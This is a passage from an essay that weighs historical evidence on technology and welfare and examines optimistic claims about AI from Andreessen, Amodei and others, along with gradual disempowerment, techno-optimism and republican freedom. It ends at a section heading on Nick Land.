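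Skeletons can mislead us about health because an illness has to last for some time before it marks bone. A damaged skeleton may belong to someone who survived an infection that killed others quickly. But even on a generous reading of this evidence, farming didn't make the average early farmer healthier. It did feed far more people, and world population rose from a few million before farming to perhaps 200 or 300 million by the year 1. The change could count as a great improvement if we add up the welfare of everyone alive, or as a loss that lasted for millennia if we look at the average person.

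Britain's industrial revolution has better records. *Engels' Pause* (2009), by the economic historian Robert Allen, compares output per worker with real wages, or what a worker's pay would buy. Allen named the early period of the industrial revolution after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
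| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
| Whole period | about +177% | about +150% |

Workers received close to their share of the gains over the whole 120 years, but they received little of them in the first sixty, when the share going to profits grew. A fifteen-year-old who started work in 1780 would have been 75 in 1840, so the later wage rises came too late for almost everyone of that generation. Better health did not make up for low pay either. Life expectancy at birth in England stayed near 40 from the 1820s to the 1860s, and it was much lower in the big industrial towns. The length of the pause in wage growth is still in dispute, because the wage series by Gregory Clark, another economic historian, rises earlier and faster than the one Allen used.

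The long-run figures are much better. Average life expectancy worldwide was about 30 years in 1800 and is about 73 now. Roughly three quarters of humanity lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with about a tenth today. Because the population has grown, the number of extremely poor people is about the same now as in 1820, around 800 million. But the number who are not extremely poor has risen from under 300 million to more than seven billion, which is an improvement by almost any standard.

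Past technologies probably raised human welfare overall, if "overall" means over the last two centuries and for nearly everyone alive at the end of them. That record is little reassurance about the next thirty years. "AI will be good for humanity" can be a claim about people born in 2150 or about today's working-age adults, and the industrial revolution supports the first claim much better than the second.

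### Did the gains arrive by themselves?

Technology can help raise welfare, but it does not do so automatically. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make this argument in *Power and Progress* (2023), where they use the term "productivity bandwagon" for the common optimistic assumption that workers' pay rises along with productivity. They argue that workers shared in the gains only when the technology made additional workers more useful and workers had enough countervailing power, through unions, votes or the threat of unrest, to claim a share.

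The first condition depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Suppose a warehouse employs 100 people to move 10,000 parcels a day, then buys robots and needs only ten people to move the same number. Output per worker has risen from 100 parcels a day to 1,000. But an eleventh worker would add almost nothing, so the firm has no reason to compete for one, and wages need not rise. If the robots had created new work that only people could do, the firm would have wanted more workers.

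The cotton gin shows that even a profitable and widely adopted machine can be a disaster for the people who work with it. Leo Marx mentions Eli Whitney's gin among the inventions that American schools taught as steps in the advance of civilisation. The gin made it cheap to remove the seeds from cotton, which made growing cotton profitable across the American South. Planters responded by extending slavery, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. The market mechanism worked as described, and buyers of cloth got lower prices, but enslaved people had no power to make it benefit them.

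Defenders of automatic progress have two good replies. The first is that competition passes most of an invention's value to its users. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy had kept only about 2.2 per cent of the benefits of their innovations since 1948. The second is that British wages began to keep pace with productivity around the middle of the nineteenth century, before Parliament gave most urban working men the vote in 1867 and secured the legal position of unions in 1871. Allen explains the change without these reforms. In his account, early industry needed more capital than the country had, so profits rose, the owners reinvested them, and wages rose once there was enough capital for each worker.

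Health had a different history, because cheaper consumer goods did not provide sanitation. Life expectancy in British cities improved markedly after about 1870, when local governments borrowed heavily to build waterworks and drains. Many of the people who benefited had only recently gained the vote. Historians still argue about how much of the improvement came from sanitation and how much from better food, but municipal sewers did not follow automatically from industrial technology.

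Political economists have tried to model the role of unrest. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism persists, builds on work by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. In the model, an elite decides how much income to share, and everyone else can revolt. The elite shares just enough to make revolt not worth the risk. Because no revolt takes place, an observer might think the elite shared its income voluntarily, when it was responding to the threat of revolt. The paper concedes that a model in which nobody ever revolts can't explain historical uprisings, and it treats Russia before 1917 as a case where the rulers refused to share.

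Power doesn't fully explain prosperity either. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) collects the main objections to Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier theory, which treated political institutions as the main cause. Jeffrey Sachs stresses geography and ecology. Joel Mokyr thinks culture and ideas drove the great rise in living standards. William Easterly doubts that anyone can install good institutions from above.

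These accounts suggest that the claim that progress needs no special effort is about half right. Competition seems to cut prices without anyone organising it, and may eventually raise wages as well. But clean water, shorter working hours and the abolition of slavery took deliberate effort, much of it against resistance. An optimist could reply that societies have usually made the effort in the end, so reform is part of the default too. That may be true, but the forecast then becomes that AI will be good if enough people still have the means to insist on it.

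### What happens when institutions no longer need people

The best-known challenge to applying the old mechanisms to AI concerns whether people would keep those means. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have stayed roughly in line with what people want partly because people control them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but much more because these systems can't run without people. It is easy to overlook how much depends on this, because nobody has seen a modern economy or state that could run without people. The paper argues that AI could gradually remove this dependence without any AI system seizing power.

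Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of output for over a century. Firms make things that people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work more cheaply, workers may have no comparable tasks to move to. Most people would then stop earning wages, and firms would have less reason to make what those people want.

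Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages first rise as AI spreads, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. In that case, several years of rising pay would look like strong evidence for progress by default shortly before wages collapsed.

Ideas and customs have always depended on people to keep and spread them. A creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep an idea in circulation no matter how badly it served people. Kulveit and colleagues compare one milder possibility with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists now produce and share more work than before but have little influence on the states around them.

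The state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted a skilled workforce and a willing army had reasons to build schools and grant rights. Police officers and soldiers could refuse orders, and the population could revolt as a last resort. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing and defence would have fewer of these reasons to listen to its population. In the terms of *Crisis without Collapse*, the elite would no longer have to share much to prevent a revolt, because a revolt would be unlikely to succeed.

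Kulveit and colleagues cite *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar income and can therefore neglect their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but political scientists disagree about it. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found in 2011 that reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained a very responsive one. Democracies also transfer a great deal of money to pensioners, most of whom do no paid work, because pensioners vote and working people expect to grow old. Deliberate control, such as voting, can evidently do much to keep a state responsive to people it doesn't depend on economically, at least while most of the electorate still works.

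Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to repair another shifts the burden onto the system making the repair. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them.

The fullest reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, calls itself very rough notes but identifies a real gap in the economic argument. It argues that if human labour becomes worthless, income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are human. AI systems could invest on their behalf. People with money would still decide what culture to pay for, and others would copy those who used AI to live well. Politicians and company heads, warned by honest AI advisers, would have strong reason to coordinate before they lost control. The notes estimate that scenarios in which *all* humans lose power, even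 though engineers have solved the technical alignment problem, are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. In a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter similarly observed that shareholders already profit from companies whose workings they barely understand.

Ownership is a weaker protection than these replies suggest. A person with savings and a job can survive losing the savings, but someone who lives entirely on dividends can survive only as long as courts and governments protect the shares. More importantly, the outcome the critics predict is also bad. Only a small fraction of people own substantial capital, so if the critics are right, a few people remain very powerful while most of humanity loses its income and leverage. That is not what optimists mean when they say AI will improve human life. The dispute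 is about whether the owners would eventually be disempowered too.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that scenarios of gradual decline contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies debate, organise and fight. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who holds that a new technology makes new things possible but people decide whether to do them. Jedlička thinks the most disruptive events might come from people's expectation of powerful AI, before it arrives.

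Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider resistance and explain why it could fail. But they give few concrete cases in which the incentive to harm people would be too strong for voters, owners and governments together to overcome. Jedlička's objection still doesn't support the argument that progress comes by default, because if conflict is what keeps AI from going badly, somebody has to fight. He expects the outcome to branch or reverse depending on who does.

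The old mechanisms may well continue to work if AI spreads slowly and leaves people with plenty to do, as proponents of the normal-technology view expect. They look less reliable the more completely AI replaces people, because the historical evidence for them comes from tools that needed people. Yet when optimists promise the largest benefits, they often have in mind AI that replaces nearly all human work.

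### Drawing from the urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts the inference from past inventions for another reason. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but it cannot put a ball back once it has drawn it.

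Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium or plutonium that only a state can easily produce. Nobody knew this in advance, and physics might have turned out otherwise. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with sand, glass and an electric current, cities might not have survived the discovery. Competition and falling prices played no part in preventing this.

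A clean record guarantees little about future draws. Suppose people have drawn 100 balls, none of them black, and began by treating every possible proportion of black balls as equally likely. The chance that the next ball is black is then about 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next 100 draws is about 50 per cent. The exact figures depend on that starting assumption, and nobody knows how to count inventions. The figures also hold only if people keep drawing from the same urn, which anyone who calls AI unprecedented would deny.

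The historical record is also subject to survivorship bias, since only societies that survived can look back and feel reassured. If 1,000 civilisations make only safe inventions, and another 1,000 make ten inventions each, every one with a 10 per cent chance of destroying its makers, about 349 of the second group will survive. Historians in every surviving civilisation will report that no invention has ever destroyed it, whether its inventions were safe or it was lucky.

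Survival is still some evidence of safety. In the example, a survivor picked at random has about a 74 per cent chance of belonging to the safe group, up from 50 per cent before anyone knew who had survived. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, rejects the claim that this kind of selection biases estimates of catastrophic risk. Any such bias would affect only estimates of disasters that leave nobody to record them, and people can still observe near misses.

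A milder version of the problem is easier to demonstrate. Europeans used ships and guns to kill or drive out Indigenous peoples, who contributed very little to the histories that describe those technologies as improving life for Europeans. An average over today's population also leaves out people who have no descendants in it.

### Harmful unless proven safe

As a forecast, the view that radically new technology is harmful unless somebody proves it safe needs the same kind of support as progress by default. Someone who gives up progress by default for this opposite view would have to show that past technologies did harm overall, through mechanisms that operate by themselves, and that these mechanisms will operate for AI.

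The long-run figures for life expectancy and poverty count heavily against the first of those claims. Many confident fears also proved wrong. In the 1970s, critics of in vitro fertilisation predicted that it would produce damaged children, but millions of healthy people have since been born through it. Some harmful mechanisms are automatic, such as a factory's incentive to dump waste in a river that nobody owns, but so are some beneficial ones. Bostrom's urn shows only that a ruinous invention is possible, which isn't enough to support the pessimistic forecast. Novelty doesn't support it either, because it makes past harms as poor a guide as past benefits.

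"Harmful unless proven safe" makes more sense as a rule about who has to produce the evidence. Medicine roughly follows this rule. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children worldwide, but in very few in the United States. The rule also harms patients who die while a good drug waits for approval, though they are harder to identify. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict version of the rule would forbid everything, including the delay, which carries its own risks.

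Drug regulators can ask for proof because a company can give a drug to a few thousand people before selling it to millions. Developers can similarly test an AI model for some dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons. But the harms that Kulveit and colleagues describe could occur even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked, so no test of a single system would detect them. A rule that required proof that AI would not cause these harms before anyone used it would amount to a ban.

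A more workable rule would require stronger evidence for decisions that are harder to undo. A city that tries AI tutors in ten schools can compare those pupils with others and return to its old lessons if the tutored pupils do worse. A government that replaces most of its soldiers and officials with AI would find it far harder to go back, and people who wanted it to reverse the change would have lost much of their power to pressure it.

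## Techno-optimism and the promise of emancipation

In *Techno-optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad, and he works out what techno-optimists would have to show. He thinks the strongest versions of the stance can't be defended. His own optimism depends on people working for a good outcome.

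### What a techno-optimist has to show

Techno-optimists can differ from one another in at least four ways:

- *Strength.* They may expect good to prevail over bad by a little or overwhelmingly.
- *Time.* They may think good prevails already, or only that it will in future.
- *Certainty.* They may consider the outcome inevitable, likely or just possible.
- *The role of technology.* They may think technology is enough by itself, or that it is one of several things people need.

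Two optimists about AI can therefore agree on very little. One may believe AI will bring abundance whatever governments do, while the other sees a fair chance of a somewhat better century if governments act well.

Danaher argues that every version of techno-optimism needs four premises. Suppose an optimist starts from child mortality. The *facts premise* is a claim about what has happened or will happen, here that more than 40 per cent of children died before the age of five in 1800 and about 4 per cent do now. The *values premise* is a standard by which this is good. The *evaluation premise* is that the good facts outweigh the bad ones, so she has to weigh the surviving children against climate change, nuclear weapons and much else. The *technology premise* is that technology plays a key role, in this case through vaccines, drains and fertiliser. Popular books about progress often contain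 hundreds of pages of evidence for the facts premise and very little for the evaluation premise, which is harder to support because there is no agreed way to weigh the good against the bad.

Danaher considers five critiques of techno-optimism. According to the *values critique*, optimists count the wrong things, such as income and gadgets, and leave out equality or the natural world. An optimist can reply by counting more things. Some gains, such as fewer child deaths, would still count under almost any ethical theory, but counting more things also means counting more losses.

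The *treadmill critique* is that people soon get used to improvements, such as central heating, and then want something else. An optimist can answer that a benefit doesn't have to feel new to be real. Parents whose children have all survived may never think about vaccines, but they are still better off than parents who have lost children to disease.

According to the *sustainability critique*, today's gains come at the expense of the future because people achieved them by using fossil fuels and other things that run out or do damage. Optimists usually reply that better technology can allow prosperity without the damage. Britain provides some support for this reply, since it has roughly halved its domestic greenhouse gas emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown. However, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2025.

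According to the *irrationality critique*, optimism is wishful thinking. One reply is that confidence can help bring about what people hope for. The philosopher William James gave the example of a climber who is more likely to leap across a gap successfully if he believes he can. Large projects work similarly, because few people will spend years on something they consider hopeless. But this argument justifies confidence only where effort can affect the result, and confidence may also lead people to attempt things they cannot do.

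The last objection is the *insufficiency critique*, that technology alone is not enough. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but smallpox kept killing people until the 1970s. The final campaign depended on health workers tracing cases village by village and on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. Danaher largely accepts this critique.

He concludes that nobody can defend strong techno-optimism, the view that technology will make good prevail regardless of what people do. He keeps a modest version, in which people can make good prevail with technology's help if they build institutions that can choose between technologies and steer them. His optimism is mainly about human agency. It is easier to defend than a prediction, but it is weak enough that many campaigners for strict AI regulation could agree with it. It also assumes that people will keep the ability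 to steer technology, which Kulveit and colleagues fear AI could take away.

The philosopher Peter Königs thinks Danaher is wrong to define techno-optimism by whether someone expects good to prevail over bad. Suppose we could score the state of the world, with zero as the point where good and bad balance. Someone who expects technology to raise the score from minus 60 to minus 20 expects an enormous improvement, but she isn't a techno-optimist on Danaher's definition because the score stays below zero. Königs finds this implausible. He thinks people care about techno-optimism because they want to know whether to encourage or restrain a technology, and for that they only need to know whether it would make things better or worse.

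Königs asks whether the whole range of possible outcomes, with their probabilities, is better than the status quo, because a simple test of improvement would ignore risk. He imagines a technology with an 80 per cent chance of a good effect and a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who believed those figures and called herself an optimist would seem to be making a cynical joke, even though she thinks a good result is much more likely than a bad one.

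Königs's test is better suited to decisions about AI, but its answer depends heavily on what "the status quo" means. AI companies often argue that if they stop, a less careful rival will build the same system. A company's AI could be better than the rival's and still be worse than no such AI at all, so two people could agree on the probabilities and still get opposite answers from the test.

### Andreessen's manifesto and Amodei's essay

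Danaher's four premises help compare two of the best-known optimistic texts on AI. The first is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It declares what "we believe" in a long series of short statements. The second, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), describes what the world might look like if everything goes right with AI.

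| Premise | Andreessen | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Growth has raised living standards for centuries, and cheap intelligence and energy will make almost everything abundant | AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years |
| Values | Growth, abundance, achievement, strength | Health, control over one's own body and mind, fairness, democracy |
| Evaluation | He lists the benefits and presents the usual list of harms as "lies" | He describes the good outcome and mostly leaves out the risks |
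| Technology | It is the only lasting source of growth | It can do most of the work in medicine, but much less in politics |

Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he concludes that growth has to come from technology. He also claims that more technology can solve any material problem, and gives the Green Revolution as the solution to starvation and the internet as the solution to isolation. The Green Revolution did feed huge numbers of people. But hundreds of millions are still undernourished even though the world grows enough food for everyone, mainly because they are poor or live in war zones. Many people with internet access are also still lonely.

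He denies being a utopian and says he takes people as they are, but his optimism is close to the strong end of Danaher's scale. The technology news site VentureBeat summarised his belief that technological progress, powered by free markets, will "invariably" make society better.

Andreessen's account of work depends on *comparative advantage*, the economist David Ricardo's principle that people gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from surgery. In the same way, people might keep jobs that AI could do better, because the computers would be worth more doing something else. Andreessen claims that in a properly free market this guarantees high employment at any level of technology.

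However, comparative advantage does not put a floor under wages. If a company can rent the computing power to do a person's daily work for £2, it won't pay a person more than £2 a day. Amodei accepts that comparative advantage will protect workers at first, because when AI does 90 per cent of a job, people can concentrate on the other 10 per cent and may even earn more. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage no longer protects them. Amodei has the better argument, and Andreessen's own hopes support it. Andreessen wants intelligence to become "too cheap to meter", but under his theory people keep well-paid work only while machine intelligence is scarce enough to be needed elsewhere.

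Andreessen also believes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He is right that delay can kill, but Königs's test would also require him to count the people a badly built system might kill and compare the two numbers.

Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and wrote about the five to ten years that would follow. To estimate its effects, he asks what would still hold people back once intelligence was plentiful, just as a shortage of planes holds back an air force however many pilots it has.

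In biology he thinks the shortage is mostly one of intelligence. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives over half of all progress, and the same few researchers often make several of them. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His main predictions are:

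- *Disease.* Doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more. People might live to 150.
- *Poverty.* Perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. In a "dream scenario", poor countries' economies would grow by 20 per cent a year.
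- *Governance.* AI could help to check courts for bias and help citizens claim the public services they are entitled to. If democracies controlled the most powerful AI, they could also help people in dictatorships get around censorship.

Some of these figures are weaker than they look. Amodei says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, which puts medicine on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate they would fall by about 87 per cent in a hundred years, and a 95 per cent fall would take nearly 150 years, so his prediction depends on AI doing more than speeding up the trend. He also calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. But most of that gain came from saving children and young adults, as he partly acknowledges. An American aged 65 could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900 and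 about 18 more in 2000, a much slower rise.

His figures for Africa also leave little margin. He puts income per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 and says that growth of 20 per cent a year would bring it to China's current level in five to ten years. After five years it would be about $5,000. After ten it would reach $12,400, a little below China's level, but only if the population did not grow. With the population growing by 2.5 per cent a year, it would be about $9,700 after ten years, which would still be an astonishing improvement.

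Amodei attaches more conditions as he moves from medicine to politics. He is fairly confident about new treatments but less confident about distributing them, because corruption and weak institutions get in the way. He sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy or peace, since it can help both sides in a conflict and would make propaganda and surveillance easier. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, deny rivals the necessary chips, and offer AI's benefits to countries that join. He admits that this would require "extraordinarily wise decisions". It would also require the coalition to remain democratic while holding overwhelming military power, and he gives too little attention to the risk that it would not.

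The essay argues for the facts premise in detail, but Amodei sets the risks aside, so readers can't use it to complete the evaluation premise or apply Königs's test. In September 2025 he said things had a 25 per cent chance of going "really, really badly". If that meant extinction, Königs would have to call him a pessimist about AI. Amodei would presumably answer that the figure isn't fixed, since he wrote in the essay that people's actions could greatly change the risks. That view makes him, in most respects, one of Danaher's modest optimists.

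### What other AI executives promise

Other company heads made similar promises in 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He said this depended on developers first solving the alignment problem, and then on superintelligence becoming cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear but thought rapidly growing wealth would make new policies possible. At an investment forum in November, Elon Musk predicted that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years.

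In *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals. He presented this as an alternative to the plans of others in the industry, whom he criticised for wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". But giving people their own assistants does not prevent that outcome if employers can use similar assistants instead of staff.

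On New Year's Day 2026, Andreessen's firm reissued its podcast about the manifesto, in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answer listeners' questions. Amodei spent more of that year writing about the dangers of AI.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for patterns in how such executives write. He defines the doctrine as an excessive and often uncritical trust in technology as the best way to solve complex social problems. He listed 19 powerful people in AI, including the heads of leading companies and several investors, and collected 32 book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts published since 2017. He then chose two texts by each of the seven people who had written most extensively, 14 in all, including Andreessen's manifesto and Amodei's essay.

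Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences with codes. One code marks the belief that technology will create a better or even utopian world, and another marks the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. He counted the codes per thousand words, gave some double weight, and subtracted those that opposed the doctrine from those that supported it. For example, a 2,000-word text with six supporting sentences under a double-weight code and four under a single-weight code gets eight points in favour.

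The two most common elements of the doctrine were a near-utopian future and technology as the driver of progress, and ten of the 14 texts combined them. Pérez-Urbina argues that this combination makes AI development seem both inevitable and desirable, so that critics appear to oppose progress. In 13 texts, the writer acknowledged risks but then managed, justified or resolved them in a way that supported the doctrine. The exception was Andreessen, whose manifesto acknowledged no concerns. Pérez-Urbina classed Amodei's essay as "benign techno-optimism" because Amodei combines very high hopes with doubts that technology will be enough.

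The study describes these 14 texts well, but it can't support much beyond them. Seven people wrote them, nearly all working in the United States. Pérez-Urbina left out speeches, interviews and social media posts, which excludes Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. His codes and weights depend on one researcher's judgement. A long essay is also more likely than a short article to contain both of the elements he joined. He did not study readers and says he can't show what effect the texts had.

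Another problem is that he gives writers a point in favour of the doctrine whenever they answer a concern with a counter-argument, whether the counter-argument is good or bad. Someone who correctly refuted a false rumour about AI would therefore move closer to "techno-supremacy".

In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman writes that with AI's new abilities "we can have shared prosperity" on a scale that is unimaginable today, but he does not explain who will distribute it. In a close reading of the text, Pérez-Urbina observes that this sentence attributes the abilities to AI and treats humanity as a passive beneficiary.

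### Freedom from work

Promises like Altman's offer emancipation, or release from a constraint. In Roman law, a father emancipated a son by releasing him from paternal power, and the son could then own property. Roman masters could also free their slaves, but a freed slave usually still owed the former master respect and often labour. Anyone who promises emancipation through AI should be able to say who will be freed, from what and by whom, and who will hold power afterwards.

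The economist John Maynard Keynes made the most famous promise of freedom from work in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Many people at the start of the Great Depression thought the age of rapid progress was over, but Keynes considered the slump a temporary problem of adjustment. He expected "technological unemployment", with machines replacing workers faster than the economy could find new work for them. But he also predicted that living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. People could then satisfy their basic needs by working 15 hours a week, and would work even that much mainly because they would find it hard to stop.

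His conditions were that people control population growth, avoid wars and civil conflict, leave scientific matters to science and keep investing. He didn't think the change would be easy, because people had evolved to struggle for a living, and he feared a general "nervous breakdown" when they no longer had to. He also looked forward to a time when people would regard the love of money as a rather disgusting illness.

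In 1930, Keynes predicted that by 2030 living standards would be four to eight times higher and people would work 15 hours a week. With four years to go, output per person in Britain is between four and five times its 1930 level, but full-time employees there still work about 36 hours a week. People have taken much more free time through longer education, holidays and retirement. Keynes recognised that some needs are relative, since people want things that put them ahead of others, but he seems to have underestimated these needs. A family that wants a house near a good school has to outbid other families, however rich everyone becomes.

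Keynes says almost nothing about who would own the machines. That omission matters less in the future he describes than in one where AI does all the work, because people in his future still work 15 hours a week and could go on strike.

Amodei is less worried about meaning than about income, which he regards as the harder question. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't mind, and that he enjoys swimming and video games without being paid for them. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that life without work would be empty, though unpaid activities are easier to enjoy when you have a salary.

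### Freedom from biology

*Transhumanists* hope to free people from the limits of the human body. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the name in 1957 for the idea that humanity could transcend itself. Later transhumanists set out a programme that includes overcoming ageing, limited intelligence and involuntary suffering. Amodei's idea of "biological freedom" is fairly close to theirs, although he avoids the label and the science-fiction tone and doubts that anyone will upload minds to computers soon. He hopes that people will fully control their weight, appearance and reproduction, and that everyone will be able to choose what they want to become.

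This would be emancipation in a slightly unusual sense, because nobody imposes ageing on anyone. Still, the case for calling such cures liberation is strong, since a cure for Alzheimer's would free patients from something terrible, whoever invented it. The case is weaker for embryo screening, which Amodei expects to prevent most genetic disease. When parents choose one embryo over another, a different child is born, so no child has been freed from an illness. The freedom goes to the parents, who may be spared a great deal of grief.

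Biological freedom can also create new dependence. Insulin has freed people with type 1 diabetes from an early death, but they need it for the rest of their lives. Researchers at a clinic in Connecticut reported in 2019 that a quarter of the patients they surveyed had cut back on insulin because of its cost. If people could live to 150 only by taking a treatment every year, the company that sold it would have similar power over everyone.

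The freedom to change one's body can become pressure to change it. If most lawyers at a firm took a drug that let them concentrate for 14 hours, a colleague who refused it might lose her job. The transhumanist Anders Sandberg includes the right to refuse modification in "morphological freedom". Amodei also opposes coercion, but he discusses refusal mainly as an "opt-out problem", with people making poor decisions and rejecting technologies that would help them. Some people will refuse for better reasons, such as distrusting the company or liking their lives as they are.

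The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears that enhancement would undermine equal rights, because enhanced people might claim to deserve more. Defenders of enhancement can reply that people already differ greatly in strength and intelligence, and that modern democracies don't give cleverer citizens more votes. That is true, but many of those democracies long denied the vote to people they considered inferior.

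### The kindly master

Suppose AI produced everything people need, and whoever controlled it gave generously. The republican tradition in political theory, which goes back to ancient Rome, has an old test for this situation. Its best-known modern defenders are Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner. The test imagines a slave whose kind master never beats him, gives him whatever he wants and lets him do as he likes. If freedom just means that nobody interferes, the slave is free. Republicans say he isn't, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. On their view, people are free only when nobody has this sort of unchecked power over them, a condition Pettit calls *non-domination*.

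Amodei mentions a possible economy that comes close to this case. AI systems would run a capitalist economy and give people large amounts of resources, based on what the systems judged it made sense to reward. He stresses that this judgement would ultimately come from human values, that the idea could have many problems, and that it is only one of several options. Most people in this economy could be rich and healthy, but republicans would say that nobody was free if nobody could overrule the systems or live without them.

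Andreessen has a similar worry about a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He worries only about dependence on the state, although a person who lived on gifts from a company would be at least as dependent. He wants people to earn wages instead, but wages protect their independence only as long as employers need their work.

Republican political theorists object to only some kinds of support. A pensioner and a courtier might receive the same sum, one from the state and the other from a king. The pensioner has a legal right to her money, can sue if it stops, and can vote against a government that threatens to cut it. The courtier has to keep the king happy, so he flatters him and doesn't criticize his decisions. An income from AI could resemble either, but it would be closer to a pension if people could take the payer to court,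 vote on the rules or switch to another supplier.

Critics of the republican view, including the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a master is almost certain never to interfere, the slave has nearly as many options as anyone else. This objection has some force for AI, because engineers hope to build systems that are far more reliable than any human master. But people would need a way to know that a system was reliable and would remain so. Even someone who accepts Carter and Kramer's view therefore has a practical reason to want courts and elections, in case the system is less reliable than they believed.

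Another objection is that the republican standard makes everyone unfree, because any large enough group of neighbours could gang up on a person and no constitution can rule that out entirely. Republicans can answer that domination comes in degrees, and that organising thousands of neighbours is much harder than changing one set of instructions to an AI system.

It is less clear who the master would be. Pettit treats domination as something agents do, so a machine with no will of its own couldn't dominate anyone. In that case the power would belong to whoever could change the machine's instructions, perhaps a company or a government. If the machine did have goals of its own, it could be the master. Either way, a recipient would have the same reason to want a check on that power.

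People value other things besides non-domination. A mother whose child has malaria would take the cure from a kindly master, and she would be right to. She may already depend on a landlord or an employer who is much less kind, and a steady income from AI could let her leave. She would then be freer in her daily life but dependent on whoever paid the income. A legal right to the income would protect her only while a court could still enforce it against whoever controlled the machines.

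## Accelerationism: speed as an aim

Andreessen ends his manifesto with a list of "patron saints" of techno-optimism that includes the English philosopher Nick Land, as The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* notes. Land is a surprising choice because Andreessen believes that the "techno-capital machine" works for people, while Land wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Both think the machine should run faster, but they disagree about whether any people will remain to benefit.

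*Accelerationists* want to speed up technological or capitalist change, for very different reasons. Vincent Lê's *The no-human future* (Aeon, 2026) traces the word to the cultural theorist Benjamin Noys, who applied it in 2010 to French-inspired thinkers who hoped to radicalise capitalism on the principle "the worse the better". White supremacists later adopted it for terrorism that aims to bring down society, and the head of Australia's security agency meant them when he named "accelerationists" as a threat in 2024. These white supremacists have little in common with people who want faster AI.

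### Land: a process with no master

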